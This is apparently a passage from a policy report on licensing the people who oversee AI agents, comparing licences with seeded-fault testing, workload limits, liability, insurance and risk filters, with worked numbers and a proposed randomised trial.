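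A government can find out how far these skills carry over from one kind of work to another by giving several hundred people both the payment test and the programming test. If people's scores on one test barely predict their scores on the other, a general licence to oversee AI agents would mislead employers. Separate licences for each kind of work would be more accurate, but they would require more examinations, each with its own supply of faults for candidates to find.

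New models create a similar problem over time. Suppose a company releases a new version of its agent every four months, and each version eliminates a third of the original kinds of failure that remain. After a year, 30% of the failures in the examination would still occur, and after two years, 9%. Each new version will also fail in ways the examination didn't cover. Replacing 10% of the faults each year, as the airport did with its images, would be much too slow.

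### How long a pass should stay valid

Some of what an examination measures should stay relevant longer than knowledge of one model's mistakes. Hofer and Schwaninger note that screeners differ a lot in how well they cope with rotated or partly hidden objects, and that these differences seem to depend more on stable visual abilities than on training. If something similar is true of overseers, a test of general ability could stay valid for years.

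A sensible licence might therefore require a general examination every three to five years and a short test on new kinds of failure within weeks of a major change to the agent. The three to five years is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how quickly overseers' scores fall. A licensing authority could measure this by testing a random sample of licence holders on fresh faults each year, and could shorten the period if many fell below the pass mark. The yearly simulator tests for reactor operators and the quarterly questions for internists are a poor guide, because reactors and medicine change more slowly than AI agents.

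Testing more often fails more good overseers by chance. Someone who catches 90% of faults has about a 4% chance of failing the 20-fault test, but a 36% chance of failing at least once if they take it every year for ten years. An authority that revoked licences after one failure would therefore lose many competent people. Allowing unlimited retakes would avoid this, but many weak overseers would keep their licences.

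A running total would be fairer. If the authority looked at the last 100 faults and required 80 detections, a person who catches 90% would fall short less than once in a thousand times.

### Continuous testing at work

The easiest way to collect 100 results is to seed faults in the overseer's daily work. If a clerk handles 200 requests a day and one in 100 is a seeded fault, the employer would have 80 results after 40 working days, which is enough for a reliability of 0.8. The results would also come from the agent that the clerk actually oversees, whether the clerk was tired or rested, and would cover the agent's latest kinds of failure as soon as someone added them to the seeded faults.

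The software must block every seeded payment, even if the clerk approves it. It should also reveal the test as soon as the clerk stops the payment, so that the clerk doesn't spend ten minutes phoning the supplier. Buser and colleagues describe a drawback of this kind of feedback at airports, where a screener who learns that an alarm was not a test may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A clerk could release a fraudulent payment for the same reason, so the employer should require the phone call whenever a stopped payment is not a test.

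For a clerk in a large firm, these results would be a better measure of current skill than a licence examination taken two years earlier, and a one-time licence would add little to them.

An examination would still be useful for people who have not started the job, especially if one early mistake could do serious harm. It would also help assess people who review few actions. With the same share of seeded faults, a freelancer who handles ten requests a day would need 800 working days, or more than three years, to collect 80 results, and the agent would have changed several times by then.

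Employers may also run the tests badly or dishonestly. GAO found that almost 14% of US airports sent the TSA no data from inserted images in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because some machines could not upload the results automatically. A company that profits when its overseers miss errors, such as an insurer whose agent denies valid claims, has a reason to choose easy faults. A regulator could supply some of the faults without telling the company which ones, and have the software send the results directly to the regulator.

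## Choosing between a licence and the alternatives

An overseer can miss a harmful action for lack of skill, time, information, authority or motivation. A licence mainly addresses lack of skill. Most of the alternatives address the other causes, so a legislator needs to know why overseers are missing harmful actions before choosing.

| Option | Cause of failure it addresses | Main cost | How people could game it |
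|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for overseers | Lack of skill, if the exam tests it | Fewer overseers and higher pay | Easy exams; licence holders who approve work unread |
| Voluntary certification | Lack of skill, where employers want to know about it | Fees and study time | Choosing the easiest certificate |
| Employer's duty to prove that its overseers catch errors | Anything that makes overseers miss test faults | Test faults and inspections | Easy faults and tip-offs |
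| Licence for the company that uses the agent | Too few staff, weak authority, poor software | Applications and inspections, which weigh most on small firms | A good manual that nobody follows |
| Workload limit | Haste and fatigue | More staff, or slower agents | Counting several actions as one |
| Liability and insurance | An employer's indifference to harm that falls on others | Premiums and legal fees | Exclusions, and companies with nothing to lose |
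| Filtering | Attention wasted on safe actions | Harmful actions that nobody sees | Labelling profitable actions as low-risk |

### Certificates for people and products

A voluntary certificate can use the same exam as a licence without stopping anyone from working, so a bad exam does less damage. The certificate's weakness is that the customer picks the certifier.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how this could go wrong under a White House accord of September 2026. The accord asks AI developers to bring in outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls and agree on a narrow scope, and customers might read the favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules for assessors, but the risk is real. An employer could similarly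 send its overseers on whichever course has the highest pass rate.

Much of the recent activity concerns certificates for AI products. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the US accountants' institute has joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a review of the business risks of AI agents, including technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. In November, BlackLine said it was the first financial operations platform using agents to earn AIUC's certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The accounts clerk's employer may learn from such a certificate how reliable the payment agent is, but not whether the clerk would notice a forged invoice.

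Both certificates and licences can attract people who would leave the work to AI. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models academic peer review and finds that once AI is good enough, people who used to decline review requests accept them and let the AI do the work, so the pool of reviewers grows but average effort falls. Similarly, if a licence raised overseers' pay, some holders might just ask a chatbot whether to approve each action, which their employer could do without them.

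### Making the employer prove that oversight works

A law could instead require an employer to show that its overseers catch, say, 70% of seeded faults without stopping more than 5% of sound actions. The employer could choose to meet this standard through better training, shorter queues or a clearer screen. Such a law is the only option in the table that covers every cause of failure, because it measures how well the overseers perform.

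In US medical testing, a similar duty already falls on the laboratory. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a bacteriology laboratory must score at least 80% in each round of proficiency testing, and failing to take part counts as unsatisfactory.

Repeated testing would also reveal a decline that an entry exam cannot. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on the code fell by 22%. The reviewers had not become more lenient across the board, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers had no direct measure of the code's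 quality, which seeded faults would provide. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, both of which an employer could do immediately.

The regulator would have to supply some of the faults, both to prevent cheating and because few small firms could build their own.

### Licensing the company

A licence for the company goes further, because the regulator can stop the company from using the agent at all. Britain plans to license the operators of driverless vehicles in this way. For office agents, the licence conditions could follow Data & Society's advice to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, and to secure access to the records needed to investigate failures.

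Unlike an individual licence, these conditions apply to the manager who sets the length of the queue. But revoking the licences of banks or hospitals would hurt their customers or patients, so they may not believe the regulator would do it. The regulator also needs smaller penalties, such as a cap on how many actions the agent may take each day until the company's test results improve.

### Workload limits

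Screening cervical smears resembles the overseer's job because readers look through mostly normal slides for rare abnormal ones. US law limits how many slides they may read. Under the federal rule, as reproduced on omb.report, a supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the cases the reader called negative, and reassesses it at least every six months. Nobody may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours. In proposed revisions to its standards, the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, gives a ceiling of 80 gynaecological slides over at least eight hours, an average of at least six minutes each.

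Tying the limit to the reader's own results would suit AI oversight. A clerk who catches 90% of seeded faults could be allowed to handle more requests than one who catches 60%.

How a rule counts work matters as much as the limit it sets. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide counts as half if the reader looks only at areas picked out by a machine, and as one and a half if the reader then examines the whole slide. A reader who looks only at the selected areas could therefore see 200 slides a day under a limit of 100. An employer of overseers could similarly count a bundle of fifty payments as one "action".

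Without a limit on their queue, hurried reviewers have good reason to check less. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that reviews AI output while other work waits. Each minute spent on one item delays everything behind it, so as the queue grows, the most efficient policy is to pass more low- and medium-risk items unchecked and spend less time on the rest. Unlike more training, a legal limit on the queue would change that reasoning.

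### Liability and insurance

Liability works on the company's motivation, but it can fall on the developer of the AI or on whoever uses it.

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model whether an AI's developer or the professional who uses it should be liable for its errors. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the AI. Making the user liable is better only if it leads the user to check the output and that checking is critical. Two of their results complicate the case for licensing. People can stop checking a more accurate AI while checking is still worthwhile, and when people are better at checking, the developer can invest too little in accuracy. Some of the benefit of better overseers could therefore be lost unless the developer also remains liable.

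An insurer that pays for missed errors has a reason to measure them, and could charge less to firms that catch more seeded faults. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that AIUC has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed standard for AI agents. But insurers can also decline the risk, and Bauer notes that exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. A company could also run its agents through a subsidiary with few assets, leaving little to collect after an accident.

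Bauer's own model, from September 2026, covers penalties that companies promise to pay if the human expertise behind their AI fails. Clients can't see whether that expertise is real, so a large promised payment could be evidence that it is. If a failure costs the client €100,000 and the client can prove it in court only half the time, the provider must promise €200,000 for the client to break even on average.

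Some courts will enforce a promise to pay more than the actual loss only if it protects a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, courts recognise an interest in keeping capable humans available only where such promises distinguish good providers from bad ones, which the promises can do only if courts enforce them. The model therefore has two self-sustaining outcomes. In the version calibrated to English law, courts enforce payment of four times the loss in one outcome and only the loss itself in the other, where the promises are too small to distinguish good providers from bad ones. If insurers withdrew and providers could pay only 1.5 times the loss, the market would move towards the worse outcome within three periods and would not recover when the insurers returned.

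This warning about relying on contracts to keep oversight genuine is speculative, as Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. A penalty set by statute would also avoid the circularity.

### Penalties on individual overseers

Bauer's penalties fall on companies. Fines on overseers can fail for a different reason, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls the "paradox of penalties". The paper applies the idea to AI models that audit other models, but the reasoning comes from older work on inspections and also holds for an employer who spot-checks a clerk.

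1. Suppose a proper check costs the clerk effort worth 50 cents, and the employer fines the clerk €25 whenever a spot check shows that the clerk approved a payment unread. If the employer spot-checks 2% of approvals, skipping a check costs the clerk 50 cents on average, so the clerk has no reason to prefer either.
2. Suppose a spot check costs the employer €3, and discovering a skipped check is worth €30. Spot checks then pay for themselves only if the clerk skips at least 10% of checks.
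3. The two sides settle where neither gains by changing, with the employer spot-checking 2% of approvals and the clerk skipping 10% of checks.
4. If the fine doubles to €50, spot-checking 1% is enough to deter the clerk, so the employer halves the spot checks. The clerk still skips 10%, because that figure depends only on the employer's costs and benefits.

People don't follow this theory exactly. In laboratory experiments the paper cites, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than predicted. A legislator can avoid the paradox by fixing the rate of rechecks in law, as the rule for slide readers does. If the employer had to keep spot-checking 2% of approvals, a €50 fine would make skipping cost €1 on average, twice what it saves.

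*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a reason to favour some penalty. In its model, a person accepts the AI's advice whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ/(γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI and the person would be right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right decision and β is the penalty for a wrong one. With effort worth €1 and total stakes of €10, people defer even when their own judgement would be up to 10 percentage points better. Stakes of €50 cut that to 2 points. However, no penalty in this model makes a person think independently once the AI is at least as accurate, even if the person could still catch some of its errors.

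*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on whether the final output is correct, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. It proposes paying a bonus for each error planted in the work that the person corrects.

Suppose a clerk handles 200 payments a day, each check takes effort worth 10 cents, and checking finds every error. If one payment in 1,000 is bad, the bonus for each correct decision must be €100 to make checking worthwhile, or about €20,000 a day. If the employer instead seeds faults in one payment in 100, a bonus of €10 for each one caught is enough and costs about €20 a day. The employer would also have to deduct something for false alarms, or the clerk could collect every bonus by rejecting every payment. Fines for missed real errors cost the employer nothing, but they would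 also have to rise as errors became rarer, and few clerks could pay them.

Fines are least useful when overseers have no time to check the AI's work. *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) argues that oversight exists in name only if people remain liable while AI produces more than they can read.

### Sending people only the riskiest actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a software filter that blocks actions that are always dangerous, approves low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Medical laboratories use a related method. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes a system that photographs a cervical smear and selects relevant cells for people to examine.

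In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who works in cyber security, compares universal human review to a British law of 1865 that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. Palmer prefers testing before release, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and review by a different AI model, and would reserve human review for decisions that seriously affect an individual.

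Filtering fails when the filter approves a harmful action, because no person then checks it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. Even if a fifth of the changes labelled wrong were correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have approved 33% of the truly wrong ones at high effort and 61% at low effort. A filter should do better on ordinary work, because the researchers chose deceptive cases. But fraudsters also try to deceive, and could split a €48,000 payment into ten smaller ones to stay below a threshold.

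A simple rule, such as sending every change of bank details to a person, is harder to fool than an AI's judgement. Overseers should also see a random sample of what the filter approved, so that the company learns what the filter misses.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between these options. Every number in the following table is an assumption.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
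| Actions that agents submit each day | 2,000, of which 20 are harmful |
| Overseers | 10, each reviewing for eight hours a day |
| Detection rate with 144 seconds per action | 60% |
| Effect of a licence on skill | +3 percentage points |
| Overseers left after the licence | 8 |
| Effect of time | 1 point lost for every 5 seconds less, and gained for every 5 seconds more |
| Filter | Sends people 500 actions, including 19 of the 20 harmful ones |
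| Detection rate among filtered actions | 75% |
| False alarm rate, and harm per missed action | The same in every case |

Ten people working eight hours have a combined 288,000 seconds, or 144 seconds per action, while eight people have 115 seconds per action. The licence adds 3 points, but having 29 fewer seconds per action takes away almost 6.

| Policy | Seconds per action reviewed | Detection rate among actions reviewed | Harmful actions caught per day |
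|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 144 | 60% | 12.0 |
| Licence, eight overseers left | 115 | 57% | 11.4 |
| Licence, all ten stay | 144 | 63% | 12.6 |
| No licence, two more overseers | 173 | 66% | 13.2 |
| Filter, ten overseers | 576 | 75% | about 14 |

To find the break-even point, let s be the points of skill that the licence adds, f the share of overseers it removes, T the seconds per action beforehand, and c the points lost per second. Each action gets T × f fewer seconds, so the licence improves detection only if

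s > c × T × f

Here c is 0.2 and T is 144, so s must exceed 28.8 × f. If two of the ten overseers leave, the licence has to add 5.8 points. If only one leaves, it has to add 2.9, and the assumed 3 points are just enough. If hours fell by 27%, as the highest estimate of licensing's effect on employment implies, the licence would have to add 7.8 points.

A straight line is reasonable only for small changes in time. Over the much longer reviews that filtering allows, it would predict a detection rate above 100%, which is why the 75% is a separate assumption. Bartolucci and Vivo use a curve instead:

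p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here p(r) is the chance that an error remains after r hours of review, p₀ is that chance with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Skill and time affect p(r) only through their product, κ × r, so a licence breaks even when that product stays the same. If each action gets a fifth less time, skill has to rise by a quarter. If overseers could catch every error given enough time, the licence would have to be good enough to raise detection from 60% to 68% with review time unchanged, so on this curve it needs to add 8 points instead of 6.

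### Which assumptions change the ranking

The effect of lost time on detection matters most, and the evidence on it is ambiguous. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which slide readers' time fell from 5 minutes per slide to 3.7, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. If these figures are the share of abnormal slides that readers missed, and if overseers respond in the same way, losing 29 seconds would reduce the share of harmful actions they catch by only about 1.2 percentage points. Even with eight overseers, licensing would then lead to more catches than no change, at 12.4 harmful actions a day. But the share of slides in which readers found something abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, a drop of about a fifth when time per slide fell by about a quarter. If overseers' detection fell in the same proportion to lost time, they would catch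 fewer than 11 harmful actions a day under licensing.

The filter's advantage depends on how many harmful actions it passes on to a person. If people catch 75% of those they see, the filter must pass on 16 of the 20 to do as well as making no change. If it missed a third of them, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with deceptive code at high effort, people would catch about 10 a day, the worst result of any option.

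The licence can also be the best option. Suppose the agent controls part of a power grid and most overseers don't know which commands are dangerous. A simulator course and exam add 12 points, the law requires ten people on duty, and the company raises pay enough to find them. Because dangerous commands look routine, the filter passes on only 15 of the 20. Overseers then catch 14.4 a day with the licence, compared with 13.2 with two extra overseers and about 11 with the filter. Twelve points is a lot to expect from a course, but it is less than half the gap between novice and expert radiologists who received wrong advice.

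A company could also combine a licence with a filter. With 500 filtered actions, eight licensed overseers would still have almost eight minutes for each. If losing two minutes per action didn't lower their catch rate, and the licence still raised it by 3 percentage points, they would catch 78% of 19, or nearly 15 a day. Filtering makes the loss of staff matter less, so a licence may improve oversight with a filter even if it would worsen it without one.

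Hiring two more overseers is a useful comparison because it needs no new law. At €40,000 each, they would cost €80,000 a year and catch about 290 more harmful actions over 250 working days, or roughly €280 per additional action caught. That is worth paying to stop a €48,000 fraud but not a €50 duplicate invoice.

### A trial that a regulator could run

A regulator could measure the numbers this ranking depends on by running a trial with 200 firms. Half, chosen by lottery, would use only licensed overseers from month 7. The other half would start in month 25, unless the early results were bad. From the first month, the regulator would send every firm equivalent sets of cases with planted faults. Each would be paired with a matching case that has no fault, to measure false alarms.

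The faults should enter where the agent submits its actions, before any filter or queue. A fault that nobody reviews then counts as missed, so a shortage of licensed overseers can't make the licence look successful. The regulator should also record how long overseers spend on each action, how many leave, and whether firms respond to the licence by removing human review.

Suppose each firm gets 200 faults in months 1 to 6 and another 200 in months 13 to 18, when the first group should have settled in. With a detection rate near 60%, chance moves each firm's result by about 3.5 points (one standard deviation). If real changes within firms move each result by another 4 points, comparing the changes in 100 licensed firms and 100 others gives about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect. A smaller pilot could easily miss an effect of that size.

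Overseers who fail the exam might move to firms that don't yet need a licence. This would make oversight worse in the unlicensed group, so the licence would look more effective than it is. It would also hide the shortage of overseers that a national rule would cause. Using the lottery to choose local labour markets instead of individual firms would reduce both problems, though remote overseers could still switch, and the trial would need more firms.

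With another 100 firms, the regulator could test a workload limit at the same time. The comparison is worth the extra expense, because licensing may improve oversight but still help less than a workload limit would.

The law should expire in month 48 unless the legislature renews it, because states seldom repeal licences. It should also set the standard for renewal before the trial begins, since supporters could otherwise pick whichever measure happened to improve. A reasonable standard would be a rise of at least 2 percentage points in the share of all seeded faults caught, with a rise of no more than 1 percentage point in false alarms.
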